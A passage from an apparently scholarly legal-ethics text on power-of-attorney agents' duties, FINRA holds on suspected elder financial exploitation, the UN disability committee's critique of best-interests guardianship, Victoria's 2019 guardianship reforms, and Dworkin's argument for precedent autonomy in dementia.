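Under the 2006 act, a power takes effect at once unless the principal provides otherwise. According to the comment, anyone she can trust with a springing power should also be trustworthy enough for an immediate one. But the later job requires more trust, because she can dismiss a bad agent now and won't be able to once she loses capacity. That is also a good reason to start early. If her son pays a few bills this year, she can check the statements and revoke the power if she dislikes what she sees. With a springing power, he would first act for her when she could no longer judge how he was doing. An immediate power has its own risk, since a dishonest son can use it before she needs any help.

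### The duties in section 114

Before the 2006 act, agents had little guidance. Whitton cites one scholar who described their role as "unscripted" and another who called it "uniquely directionless". The commission sought to remedy this with section 114 of the act. The West Virginia Legislature's enacted version, *§39B-1-114. Agent’s duties*, begins with three duties that apply whatever the power of attorney provides. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave him.

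The other duties apply unless the document changes them. The agent must:

- act loyally for the principal's benefit;
- avoid conflicts of interest that would stop him acting impartially in her best interest;
- show the care, competence and diligence that agents ordinarily show in similar circumstances;
- keep a record of everything he receives, spends and does for her;
- cooperate with whoever makes her health care decisions;
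- try to preserve her estate plan, as far as he knows it, if that is consistent with her best interest.

Under the last duty, her best interest can override a plan she made herself, which reverses the usual order. If her will leaves a cottage to her niece, the agent should try not to sell it while other money can pay for her care, but he may sell it when nothing else is left. The niece cannot sue him for failing to preserve the plan if he acted in good faith.

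For everything else, the principal's known expectations come first. Whitton quotes the official comment, which bases this rule on a preference for substituted judgment because it "better protects an incapacitated person's self-determination interests". Buchanan and Brock gave the same reason. It is stronger for an appointed agent than for most surrogates, since the principal chose the agent, and may well have done so because he knew how she liked things done.

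The agent only has to follow the person's expectations as far as he actually knows them. A guardian in Washington must also consider preferences he could reasonably discover, so as the rules are written, a guardian who has never met the person must do more to find out her wishes than the son she appointed as her agent. The son's duty of care may require him to ask her while she can still answer, but section 114 does not state this explicitly.

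Whitton illustrates the difficulty with Douglas, who appoints his wife as his agent and names their elder son, aged 26, to take over if she cannot act. Over the years the couple have paid the deposit on the elder son's house, their daughter's law school fees and the younger son's legal bills after a drink-driving offence. They adjust each child's inheritance to even things out. Douglas's wife knows all this, so the document need not explain it, and writing it down might tie her to instructions that no longer suit the children. But the elder son knows little about what his siblings received, and he and his brother are rivals. If he takes over, he won't know what his father expects and will have to work out for himself whether helping his brother is in Douglas's best interest. A private letter, for the son to open only if he becomes the agent, might be a sensible compromise.

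An agent who stands to gain from the principal's wishes faces a different problem, because he may be unable to prove what those wishes were. Suppose a woman wants to put $50,000 into the struggling bakery owned by her son, who is also her appointed agent. She cares more about his family's security than about the return. He could hardly make the investment loyally if she had never mentioned the idea. If she told him to do it, he is following a known expectation, which is a mandatory duty and so should prevail over the default ones. But if nobody else heard her, his sister can't tell whether he followed their mother's wishes or just paid himself from her savings.

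Under Section 114, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. The common law required him to act solely in the principal's interest, but the drafters dropped that test because most agents are relatives whose affairs are already mixed up with the principal's. For example, a wife who uses her husband's money to repair their roof benefits too. Section 114 protects her, but it may not protect the baker, whose mother wanted a poor investment. The mother should write the investment into the power of attorney and adjust the duty of loyalty to allow it, a step Whitton thinks lawyers and their clients often overlook.

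### A principal who wants to keep giving

Esther, the widow in Whitton and Frolik's example, would rather support endangered species than leave an estate. Her niece Helen was her guardian. Suppose instead that Esther, before her stroke, had given Helen power of attorney.

Helen would first have to check the power of attorney. Under the 2006 act, an agent may give away the principal's property only if the document expressly grants that authority. If it doesn't, Helen must stop the donations, however sure she is that Esther would want them.

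If the document allows gifts of that size, Helen knows what Esther expects and should keep making them. She may not stop merely because the money would be better spent on keeping her aunt at home with carers. A guardian in Washington could set the gifts aside if they would unreasonably harm Esther, but section 114 has no express exception for harm.

The closest substitute is the word "reasonable". Suppose that giving at the old rate would leave Esther unable to pay even for assisted living in two years. If a reasonable expectation is one that a sensible person would have, Helen can stop the gifts, but she is then in effect applying a best-interest test. If it is what Esther might fairly expect of Helen, given everything Esther had told her, Helen has to ask whether Esther's wish extended to this situation. Esther may have spoken when she had plenty of money and never imagined that the gifts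 would leave her unable to afford a decent room. Or she may have said that she would rather live on public benefits than stop the donations.

The second reading better fits the comment's preference for substituted judgment, though it means that an agent may have to help her principal become poor. That seems acceptable if Esther thought about it with a lawyer, because the choice is then as much hers as a will would be. It is harder to accept if she signed a printed form years ago and mentioned the animals over lunch. An appointed agent usually doesn't report to a judge, so if anything a limit is needed more here than in guardianship. Esther can set one herself, for example by allowing gifts only while Helen keeps back enough for three years of care.

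### When the appointed agent is the danger

Putting expectations first also gives a dishonest agent an excuse. A son who has moved his mother's savings into his own account can claim that she always meant him to have them, and she may no longer be able to contradict him. The rule that an agent needs express authority to make gifts stops the crudest version of this. But people such as Douglas have good reasons to grant that authority, and if an agent has too little authority, the family may need a guardian after all. Whitton calls this tension between usefulness and the risk of abuse "unavoidable".

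Most of the safeguards in the act work only if somebody asks. The agent must keep records, but he need not show them to anyone unless a court orders it or someone entitled to see them asks. While the principal is alive, only the principal, a guardian, a conservator, another fiduciary acting for her, or a government agency with authority to protect her welfare is entitled to ask. The agent then has 30 days to comply, or to explain in writing why he needs up to 30 more. The principal's worried daughter is not on the list, so she would have to persuade an agency to ask, or go to court. After the principal dies, whoever administers the estate can demand the records, but the money may be gone by then.

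Appointing two agents gives limited protection, because under the uniform act each can act alone unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. If a mother appoints her son and daughter, for example, the daughter cannot by default veto her brother's withdrawals, although she must tell their mother if she knows that he is breaching his duties. A committee that adapted the act for Iowa in 2008 wanted co-agents to decide by majority instead.

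The Iowa committee also disagreed with the commission about what should happen when a court appoints a conservator. Under the uniform text, the agent keeps his authority unless the court limits or ends it. This respects the principal's choice and discourages relatives from starting guardianship cases just to displace an agent they dislike. But it also leaves an agent who is stealing in charge until the judge acts. Iowa's draft suspended the power automatically unless the document or the court provided otherwise, so an honest agent would lose his authority too.

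Whitton remarks that powers of attorney typically make the news only when an agent has abused one. News stories are a poor guide to how often such abuse happens, and most losses may never be taken to court or reported in a newspaper.

### What a broker may do

A dishonest agent often has to go through a bank or brokerage firm to reach the money, so staff there may notice the theft in time to stop it. American brokerage firms follow rules written by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rules let a firm call someone and delay a payment, but they do not make the broker the client's surrogate.

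Under Rule 4512, a firm that opens an account for an ordinary customer must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact. The firm may call this person if it cannot reach the client, thinks that her health or capacity is failing, or suspects exploitation. The contact gets no authority over the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42 per cent of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38 per cent in 2021. Of those who had not, 81 per cent did not recall anyone asking them to, and 49 per cent said they would be willing to name one.

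Rule 2165 allows a firm to place a temporary hold on a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the client, is doing so, has tried to or will try to. It applies to clients aged 65 or over, and to younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. FINRA defines exploitation to include using a power of attorney or guardianship to take the client's property, or to gain control of it by deception, intimidation or undue influence. The original rule covered only payments out of the account, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) extended it to trades.

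The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must tell everyone authorised to use the account, and the trusted contact, about the hold and the reason for it. It may leave out anyone it cannot reach or reasonably believes to be involved. According to FINRA's answers to firms' questions, while the firm investigates it may also avoid telling someone it only suspects.

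The hold can then last through several stages, unless a regulator, agency or court ends or extends it:

| Stage | Business days | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 | A reasonable belief that there is exploitation |
| First extension | 10 | An internal review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 30 | A report to a state regulator, agency or court as well |
| Three further extensions (proposed in 2026) | 30 each | Follow-up with the authority, no reply, and the same belief |

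A broker may place a hold under FINRA's Rule 2165 only if he thinks that somebody is exploiting the client. Suppose a client of 80 who has become forgetful decides, unprompted, to put half her savings into a gold mine. The broker may ring her trusted contact about her memory, but neither her decline nor a bad decision is enough for a hold. If he suspects exploitation, he may hold a payment even by a client of 66 whose mind is sharp. The rule is closer to the High Court's power over people under pressure than to the Mental Capacity Act. The firm has no duty to act on its suspicions, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* made clear when the rule was new. A firm that places a hold within the rule's limits has a defence if anyone accuses it of breaking certain other FINRA rules by doing so.

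### The changes proposed in 2026

The present limit is 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. Firms complained that this was often too short, because the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults had not finished or even replied by then. The agencies' national association told FINRA that many financial exploitation cases take more than a year. In January 2026 FINRA therefore proposed three further extensions, which would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or 29 weeks.

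It also proposed a new Rule 2166, a "speed bump" for customers of any age or capacity. If a firm reasonably believed that someone was defrauding a customer, it could delay a payment or trade for five business days and talk to her in the meantime. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, asked for ten days or more, saying that firms often need longer to investigate. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, supported the changes but wanted clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief. Yon (2026), an individual investor, feared "unjustified interference" in the name of protection.

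On 13 August FINRA sent the SEC a revised proposal with a ten-day speed bump. The proposal kept the 145-day maximum and would let firms use the friendlier term "emergency contact" and apply one contact to all of a customer's accounts (FINRA, 2026). In September FINRA (2026) still listed the filing as a proposed rule change.

Congress has approved a similar power for mutual fund companies. The House passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act by 414 votes to 2 in June 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *House Passes Committee Bill to Combat Financial Fraud and Scams*, and the Senate later approved it without objection. UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors* reports that when an investor cashes in her units, the company could delay payment for 15 business days and then another 10. Companies using the power would have to ask investors for a trusted contact. The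 bill still needed the president's signature.

### Delay or refusal?

Ann Wagner, the bill's sponsor, defended an earlier version in 2023 by saying it "does not stop this trade from going through" (Fox Business, *House passes bill to protect elderly, vulnerable Americans from financial exploitation*). On this view, a delay respects clients because they still make the decision.

That is persuasive when she is missing a fact. Suppose a client of 80 wants to send $60,000 to a man she met online, who says his daughter needs surgery by Friday. Scammers create urgency to keep people from checking. If the firm waits a few days, talks to her alone and shows her how such frauds work, she may cancel the payment herself. A flat refusal would also protect the money, but she might still believe him and look for another way to pay. The delay is like stopping Mill's traveller before the unsafe bridge, and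 Feinberg justified temporary intervention in the same way.

However, FINRA states that the aim of the speed bump is to persuade the customer not to go ahead. Persuasion is compatible with an adult's autonomy if she can hear the argument and then do as she likes, but under Rule 2165 she cannot end the hold by telling the firm that she understands the warning and still wants to pay. The firm may continue the hold as long as it has a reasonable belief in exploitation and meets the conditions for each extension. Explaining the warning to her might take an afternoon. To justify the remaining weeks of the hold, the firm needs a better reason than her ignorance, such as evidence that the man has frightened her or worn her down, or that she lacks capacity for this decision. The proposed extra extensions would depend partly on an agency's failure to reply, which is not evidence of pressure or incapacity.

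A long delay can also amount to a refusal. If a client's deposit on a flat near her sister is due on Friday, she may lose the flat because of a fifteen-day hold. Someone with a terminal illness may die before a 29-week delay ends. A hold on a withdrawal can be worse than a refusal in one respect, because it keeps the money where it is, whereas a client whose broker declines to buy shares in the gold mine can take her money to another firm. FINRA concedes that some investors may find that holds restrict their autonomy more than the protection justifies, and that it cannot estimate the cost. Firms often earn fees on the assets they keep, which is a reason for someone else to check their suspicions.

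None of this applies when someone other than the client gives the order. If a client's son uses his power of attorney to send her savings to himself, a broker who delays or refuses the payment does not override her choice, unless she wanted her son to have the money. The broker usually cannot tell at first, so he should hold the payment and ask her. If she can no longer answer, a record of what she expected is much stronger evidence than her son's word.

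For a client who can still decide, ten days seem long enough for most of what a delay can properly achieve. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), FINRA chose that period partly to give firms time to reach customers and perhaps meet them in person. The American Securities Association, another industry group, warned against "months-long freezes" for people who have done nothing wrong. Its objection is strongest when a client has capacity, has talked to the firm alone and still wants to pay. The firm should then release the money unless it has evidence, beyond the foolishness of the payment, that someone is pressuring her.

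Clients can also make mistaken holds less likely. Esther could tell her broker about her donations while she is well, so that a large transfer to a wildlife charity does not look like theft when Helen orders it. She should also name someone other than Helen as her trusted contact. If Helen is the trusted contact as well as holding the power of attorney, and the firm suspects her, it may have nobody to call but Esther, who may no longer be able to explain what she wanted.

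## Replacing best interests with will and preferences

English judges and most American guardians may decide for an adult only after somebody has found that she lacks capacity. The committee that monitors the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities thinks such a finding should never allow someone else to decide for her. It wants governments to abolish guardianship, help people make their own decisions, and stop using best interests as a standard for adults. The Australian state of Victoria adopted part of this programme when it rewrote its guardianship law in 2019. Guardians there must now follow a person's will and preferences, but they still make decisions for her and may override her to prevent serious harm.

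### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Article 12 of the Convention provides that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". Governments must give them the support they need to use it, with safeguards to ensure that the support respects their rights, will and preferences.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, its official reading of the article, divides legal capacity into two parts. Legal standing is the ability to hold rights, such as owning a house. Legal agency is the power to act on those rights, such as making a legally valid sale of the house. Mental capacity is separate from both and means a person's skill at making decisions. A country that lets a woman with dementia own her house but refuses to recognise her sale of it gives her standing without agency. The committee holds that she is entitled to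 both because she is human, and that no deficit in her mental capacity, real or supposed, can justify taking either away.

According to the committee, governments usually take agency away because of a person's diagnosis, because the person's decision looks bad, or because the person fails a test of whether they can understand and weigh the decision. The committee calls the last of these the functional approach. The Mental Capacity Act already forbids people to infer incapacity merely from a diagnosis or an unwise choice, so the main dispute with English law is over the functional approach.

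The committee requires governments to abolish even limited guardianship, and to start as soon as they ratify the treaty. Developing supported decision-making alongside guardianship is not enough. The committee also says that support must cost the person little or nothing, and that she may refuse it. Support must be available to people who communicate in ways that very few others understand, and it must not depend on a capacity assessment. An advance directive should take effect at the point the person chose in it, not when she is found to lack mental capacity. That would rule out the usual springing power of attorney.

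The best interests standard must also be abandoned for adults. If significant efforts fail to determine what an adult wants, whoever acts for her must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences". This does not apply to children, because the Convention makes their best interests a primary consideration.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made its position on substitute decision-making stricter by changing "and" to "or". Its original definition, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates* reproduces, required three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the surrogate, even against the person's will; and the surrogate decides by what he believes to be the person's objective best interests. A country whose guardians had to decide as the person would have done could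 therefore argue that its law lacked the third feature and fell outside the definition. Under the corrected version, any one of the three is enough, so a government can't comply just by changing the standard its guardians must follow.

### The argument from discrimination

The committee's case against best interests depends on its case against capacity tests. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

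1. Everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and this includes the power to act as well as the ability to hold rights.
2. A state may restrict that power only on grounds that apply to everybody alike. The committee's examples are bankruptcy and criminal conviction.
3. A test of decision-making skills takes the power away from people because of disability, or at least has that effect.
4. So the test discriminates, and a state may not use it to remove anyone's legal capacity.
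5. Without the test, the law has no good ground for letting a surrogate choose for a disabled adult by a standard it would never impose on other adults.
6. Best interests is such a standard. Disabled adults must therefore have support in its place, and their own will and preferences must settle the decision.

Suppose two sisters, one with dementia and one healthy, each accept a low offer for a house because they like the buyer. Nobody tests the healthy sister's understanding, and her sale stands. The other sister's family may ask for an assessment, and if she fails it, a surrogate can turn the offer down. The committee would call this unequal treatment.

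A defender of the test would reply that the sister with dementia, unlike the other, may misunderstand the sale. If she thinks she will go on sleeping in the house, she has not agreed to what the sale would do, and even Mill and Feinberg would let someone stop her. The committee's answer is to support her, for example by taking her to see the flat where she would live and going through the sale with her on a good morning. The committee and English law agree that she should decide if this support works, but they disagree about what should happen if it fails.

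The third step is the weakest. Some laws openly single out disability. The English Act requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and Victoria's refers to disability. The Victorian Office of the Public Advocate's *Reflections on guardianship* recommends dropping that reference, so that the tribunal would ask only whether the person can make the decision. The committee would still object, because the Convention's definition of discrimination covers a rule's effects as well as its purpose. But a rule can affect people unequally without wronging them. An eyesight test for drivers excludes blind people, and hardly anyone thinks it unjust, because drivers need to see. A defender of capacity tests can similarly argue that a person needs to understand a sale before it can be her decision.

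The committee could answer that legal capacity, unlike a driving licence, belongs to everyone. That returns the argument to its first step, where the two sides mean different things by legal capacity. Nearly everybody accepts that a woman with advanced dementia holds rights. It is much harder to accept that she can exercise all of them at every moment, since even a healthy man cannot do so under anaesthetic.

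The committee also complains that assessors using functional tests claim to see into "the inner-workings of the human mind". Assessors do get this wrong, and the psychiatrist in PB's case admitted that he could hardly tell what explained her choice. But anyone looking for the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences also has to infer what is in her mind, often from less evidence. The risk of error is therefore a reason for caution under either standard.

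The argument is more convincing about who gets tested. Healthy people make terrible decisions without anyone assessing them, while an old woman may face an assessment because she turned down a care home. A law could keep capacity tests and still correct much of that unfairness by requiring real support first and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene.

### What a Victorian guardian must do

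Victoria's *Guardianship and Administration Act 2019* took effect on 1 March 2020. Jill Hennessey, the state's attorney-general, had told parliament that it moved away from the best-interests principle, which she linked to "a paternalistic approach to disability". The Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT) may appoint a guardian only for particular personal matters, such as housing or medical treatment. Before appointing one, it must find that the person cannot decide those matters because of a disability, even with practicable and appropriate support, that the person needs a guardian, and that the order will promote the person's personal and social wellbeing. It must reassess the order within twelve months unless the order sets another date.

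The guardian should first help the person make the decision herself. If she cannot, the principles described to the Parliament of Victoria (2019) tell him how to make it:

- He gives all practicable and appropriate effect to her will and preferences, if he knows them.
- If he does not, he does what she would probably want, judging by all the information available.
- He may override her will and preferences only if this is necessary to prevent serious harm to her.

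When a guardian can't work out even what the person would probably want, he must promote her personal and social wellbeing, according to the Public Advocate, the official whom VCAT appoints as guardian when no one else is suitable. He must also advocate for her, help her develop her ability to make decisions, and protect her from neglect, abuse and exploitation. Under the Act, he must also recognise the importance of her pet, which could matter a great deal if she is choosing between her own house and a home that doesn't take dogs.

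Suppose the 84-year-old who had fallen twice lived in Melbourne and her nephew was her guardian. He would know what she wanted, so he would have to let her go home unless he foresaw serious harm that he could prevent only by overriding her. A broken hip is serious harm, but if a rail, a downstairs bed and two visits a day would make another bad fall unlikely, moving her would not be necessary.

In Victoria, VCAT can also avoid guardianship by appointing a supportive guardian, who helps the person make and communicate her own decisions and can obtain information that might otherwise be unavailable under privacy laws. The person must agree to the appointment and have capacity when she gets suitable support.

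Queensland instead amended its principles to bring them closer to human rights law (Blake, 2025, *People Living with Dementia*). But according to the Queensland Law Handbook, as updated in July 2022, anyone making a health care decision for an adult there still had to choose an option in the adult's best interests. Tasmania followed Victoria more closely. Its 2023 amending Act sets out its own principles and decision-making process, both reprinted in Public Trustee Tasmania's *Supported Decision Making Guidelines* (2023).

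None of these laws does what the committee asks. The Victorian Department of Justice and Community Safety itself calls the work of guardians "substitute decision making". Australia made a formal declaration about Article 12 that allows guardianship to continue. Victoria's government accepts that an order may limit the right to equality but considers the limit justified. Germany reformed its guardianship law in 2021, but two years later the committee still complained that some forms of substitute decision-making remained, according to International Disability Alliance's *Article 12 CRPD*, a collection of the committee's comments on individual countries.

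### Does the serious-harm rule bring best interests back?

A guardian who overrides someone to prevent serious harm needs some view of what is good for that person. The 84-year-old woman may think leaving her house would be worse than breaking her hip. If her nephew moves her anyway, he is ranking those harms for her, much as a surrogate would under the best interests standard.

The duty to promote wellbeing raises the same doubt, since "personal and social wellbeing" could mean the same thing as best interests. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) explains the phrase in terms of dignity, autonomy and individuality. On that reading, it is closer to welfare as judged by the person's own values than to what most people would choose. The Australian Law Reform Commission, the federal law-reform body, had recommended a different fallback. Under its *Will, preferences and rights*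 guidelines, a surrogate who cannot work out what someone would want must uphold that person's human rights in the least restrictive way. The surrogate still has to decide which right matters more for the person when liberty favours one home and health favours another, so this test may be less different from best interests than it sounds.

Even so, the Victorian rule gives a guardian much less power than best interests did. Under the old standard, he could move a woman from an adequate home to a better one that she disliked. Now he can't, because staying in an adequate home does her no serious harm. If he overrides her on one point, the Act still requires her will and preferences to direct his decisions as far as practicable. For example, if she can't stay in her house but wants to live near her neighbour, he should choose a flat nearby. Under the American harm exception, her wishes would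 lose their priority altogether.

The rule also limits what a guardian or administrator can do with money. An administrator, who manages property as an American conservator does, asked VCAT whether he could override a man's wish to receive $400 a week, because the payments would use up the man's estate. According to the Fitzroy handbook, VCAT advised that using up the estate would not be serious harm on the facts of the case. Someone applying best interests could easily have withheld the money for the man's later care.

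Blake thinks the new wording has changed results for people with dementia too. In a 2023 case, a woman known as ONJ wanted to stay in her own house with help from her partner. Her children wanted her in residential care and had not explored whether she could manage at home with community services. VCAT accepted that she lacked capacity but made her partner her guardian, so she could stay. In 2024 another woman, QBZ, wanted to live at home with her husband, although there was evidence that he could not give her the care and supervision she needed. VCAT inferred that she would want him as her guardian.

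These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a tribunal applying best interests might have reached the same result in both. VCAT received no report confirming that doctors thought ONJ would be better off in residential care, and she was physically fit. A reassessment of QBZ's needs supported her staying at home. Stronger evidence would be a case in which home was clearly dangerous and the person's wish still prevailed.

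A man called BHP and his wife both wanted him to stay in the family home, but he had been violent towards her, and VCAT decided that he needed a guardian and residential care. It refused to appoint his wife as guardian because it did not believe she could protect him from neglect. The Act allows a person's wishes to be overridden only to prevent serious harm to that person, so danger to his wife would not by itself be enough. The criminal law protects her from violence, but a guardian who kept them apart for her sake would also be overriding her wishes.

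The override does bring best interests back for a small class of decisions. This concession matters because those are often the decisions people care about most, such as whether they can go home. The committee would rather have no override. In its general comment, it tells governments to protect both the right to life and the right to take risks, but it gives no rule for a woman who walks out on freezing nights and refuses every kind of help. Someone has to decide whether to lock her door, and a narrow exception at least requires that person to explain why nothing milder would work.

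### Conflicting wishes, missing wishes and hidden influence

The general comment treats "will and preferences" as a single phrase, defines neither word, and gives no rule for conflicts between wishes. For example, a man with dementia may insist on staying at home but send away every carer. If he cannot stay there without one, his guardian cannot follow both wishes.

A supporter should start by finding out what the man dislikes. He may object to strangers in his bathroom, or to carers who arrive before he is awake, and a different carer at a different hour might solve the problem. If it doesn't, the guardian can ask which wish matters more to the man, rather than which choice would be better for him. The answer may be to let him go without care on some days. But when the evidence is balanced, a guardian who thinks the man belongs in a care home will probably conclude that he cares less about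 staying at home than he says. The phrase "best interpretation" does not prevent this. Requiring the guardian to write down the evidence on both sides would help more.

Other people express no wishes that anyone can detect. The committee replies that many of them communicate in ways others have not learned to read, which is sometimes true. A daughter may know from her mother's breathing that her mother dislikes a room. In *Supported Decision-Making* (2022), Whitlatch and Diller suggest using the life history of a person with advanced dementia as a guide. When that fails, they would adapt "facilitated decision-making", a model Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner developed for people whose will or preferences nobody can determine. They hope it would leave such people with more legal status than guardianship does.

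But more legal status does not settle what the facilitator should choose. The judges in Claire Conroy's case thought it naive to appeal to self-determination without adequate proof of what the person wanted, and the facilitator faces the same problem. For someone who has never given any sign of a preference, Victoria's instruction to promote wellbeing seems more honest than claiming to interpret their will.

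Influence is harder to deal with because it may leave no trace. A son who supports his mother can show her two care homes near his office and never mention the one near her sister. She then chooses freely between the two, and the choice is recorded as her own. The committee accepts that people who rely on support face a greater risk of undue influence. It tells governments to look for fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation, and to let outsiders challenge a supporter who is not following the person's wishes. But these signs may not be obvious when a son leaves out an option.

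Guardians can also steer people, and they have more power to do it, so the risk is not a reason to prefer guardianship in every case. But a guardian has a title and an order that a tribunal reviews. Relatives who help informally have neither, and Blake points out that nobody can tell whether they put the person's will and preferences first. Officials can mislabel formal arrangements too. According to the International Disability Alliance collection, the committee found that some measures in Azerbaijan that were supposed to provide support were substitute decision-making.

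RXO's case shows how a strong commitment to following a person's wishes can make it harder to challenge someone else's influence over them. She was 79 and about to move from Victoria to Queensland with her husband, whom VCAT described as domineering. Her daughters asked for a guardian because they thought she did not really want to go. They described family violence, and police had recently been to the house. But RXO had repeatedly said what she wanted, and had gone back to her husband after leaving him twice in 2022. The tribunal wanted "much clearer evidence" before concluding that her statements were not her own. It also said it could address implied coercive control only where there was overt evidence of actual harm and risk.

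Mr Justice Hayden needed much less evidence of pressure before separating Mr Meyers from his son, and VCAT was right to be more careful about overriding a clear and repeated wish. But evidence of harm seems to be the wrong test for influence. If RXO's husband had frightened her into agreeing, the wish to move was his, whether or not any harm had followed yet. Talking to her alone, more than once, would have been a better way to find out whether he had.

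### Evidence from tribunals and pilot projects

Researchers know little about how well supported decision-making works. In 2013 Nina Kohn and colleagues argued that there was hardly any data on how it functions in practice. Diller (2016) supports the idea but takes this criticism seriously in *Legal Capacity for All*. In 2014 the American government awarded a five-year grant for a national centre on supported decision-making. According to Whitlatch and Diller, the centre supported eighteen projects in fourteen states and the District of Columbia, and developed the first research tool for studying whether supported decision-making is related to self-determination.

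Advocates also cite decades of research that links self-determination to better lives. Much of it followed young people with disabilities after they left school. Self-determination and better lives are correlated, but that may be because people with good jobs and supportive families have more chances to decide things for themselves. Even if self-determination improves lives, researchers would still have to show that supported decision-making increases it.

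The best figures on Victoria's law are about the tribunal (VCAT) rather than the people whose cases it heard. Blake and colleagues first looked at 27 VCAT decisions from 2019 and 2020 that mentioned dementia and supported decision-making, 19 of them made after the new law was enacted. Blake then searched for the same terms from 2021 to June 2024 and found another 24. VCAT made no supportive guardianship order in any of them. It asked whether the person might have capacity with support in only a handful, and in several it rejected such an order because the person lacked capacity. In one case the person wanted a friend or relative for the role, but he was 92, lived many hours away, and declined.

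Searching published decisions for two phrases does not produce a random sample, and VCAT may have made supportive orders in cases that the search missed. Blake also had no comparable group under the old law, so her claim that wishes now carry more weight depends on how she reads the tribunal's reasons. But VCAT made no supportive orders in the 43 decisions, which suggests that the option has done little for people with dementia. This may be partly because the law excludes people who lack capacity even with support, while those who have capacity with support may be able to manage with informal help.

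After almost three years, the Public Advocate also found that more people under 65 were coming under her office's guardianship and staying longer. Younger people with intellectual disabilities had overtaken older people with dementia as her largest group of clients. She blamed this partly on Australia's national disability insurance scheme, which pays for services but is hard to use. Service providers often want someone with legal authority to sign an agreement, although the law usually doesn't require such an agreement. The law had changed the standard for guardians, but many people still had no practical alternative to having one, partly because there was no funded programme to find supportive guardians for people without family or friends.

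Whitlatch and Diller describe a similar case, that of Dolores, a retired translator in Washington, DC. She fell behind with her rent in 2015, and her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed someone to act for her. She agreed in order to keep her home, and spent about three years under guardianship. In 2018 she became the first older adult in the city to have her guardianship replaced with supported decision-making. She knew which relatives, church members and services to turn to, so her success is little evidence of how well it would work for people who can no longer keep track of who is helping them.

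People like Dolores have received less attention than younger disabled people, although most Americans under guardianship are thought to be old. In an Indiana study cited by Diller, 25.8 per cent of guardianship applications mentioned dementia, 22 per cent an intellectual or cognitive impairment and 10.5 per cent a severe mental illness. Supported decision-making grew out of the disability rights movement. The American pilots mainly recruited people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and the older people they included generally had such disabilities too. Services for older people have also tended to put protection before independence. Projects in Australia and Israel have started to test support for older people, and Whitlatch and Diller want more pilots for those whose abilities are declining.

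Results from younger people may not carry over to people who develop dementia in old age. In a Victorian project in 2016, many of the disabled participants had made so few decisions that the choices in their support plans overwhelmed them. They could get better with practice. A woman who develops dementia at 80 has usually run her own life for sixty years, which gives her supporters far more evidence of what she wants, but her abilities will decline however good the support is. Her husband and friends may also be dying or falling ill when she needs them. A study that counted her decisions at the start and two years later would probably record a failure, even if she was making twice as many as she would have without help. To detect that benefit, researchers would need to follow similar people who received no support.

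## Earlier wishes against present ones in dementia

A guardian who must follow a woman's will and preferences may find that what she wanted at 65 conflicts with what she wants at 80. Mr Abbot's children faced this conflict when they asked his doctor to ignore his directive. Philosophers usually argue about the problem using the case of a woman called Margo.

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no particular order and did not seem to remember people's names, but Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure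 her, but Dworkin concluded that the earlier refusal should govern.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier refusal

One of Ronald Dworkin's arguments is about what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in seeing what one values become real, even if one never learns of it. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, quotes his example of a game someone enjoys. People who don't enjoy it are not making a mistake, and their lives are no worse. But a parent who cares about her child's success has a worse life if the child fails, whether or not she finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about preserving his wooden boat. After his death, a friend can still look after the boat for his sake.

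Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, while her wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical one. Dworkin thought that she could no longer form critical interests, but that the ones she had formed were still hers and mattered more than her enjoyment. On this view, following her earlier refusal is in her best interests.

Dworkin's other argument is about the patient's right to run her own life. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asked why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. The "evidentiary" answer is that people usually know their own good best, as Mill argued. This gives a directive little support, because people are poor judges of what would suit them in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin rejected the answer for a different reason, which is that adults are also allowed to do things they themselves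 think are bad for them. A smoker who wishes he did not smoke may go on smoking, and a man may refuse treatment so that someone who needs it more can have it.

Dworkin preferred the "integrity" view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions, even if some do so badly. A woman with mild dementia keeps her right to autonomy if her choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led, but if they contradict one another from day to day, she has lost the ability that the right protects. This is the ability to direct her life as a whole, whereas the law tests capacity for a single decision. So on his view, a woman who can choose her lunch may still be unable to revoke an earlier decision about the end of her life. Under what Dworkin called precedent autonomy, that decision then stands unless she changed her mind while she still could.

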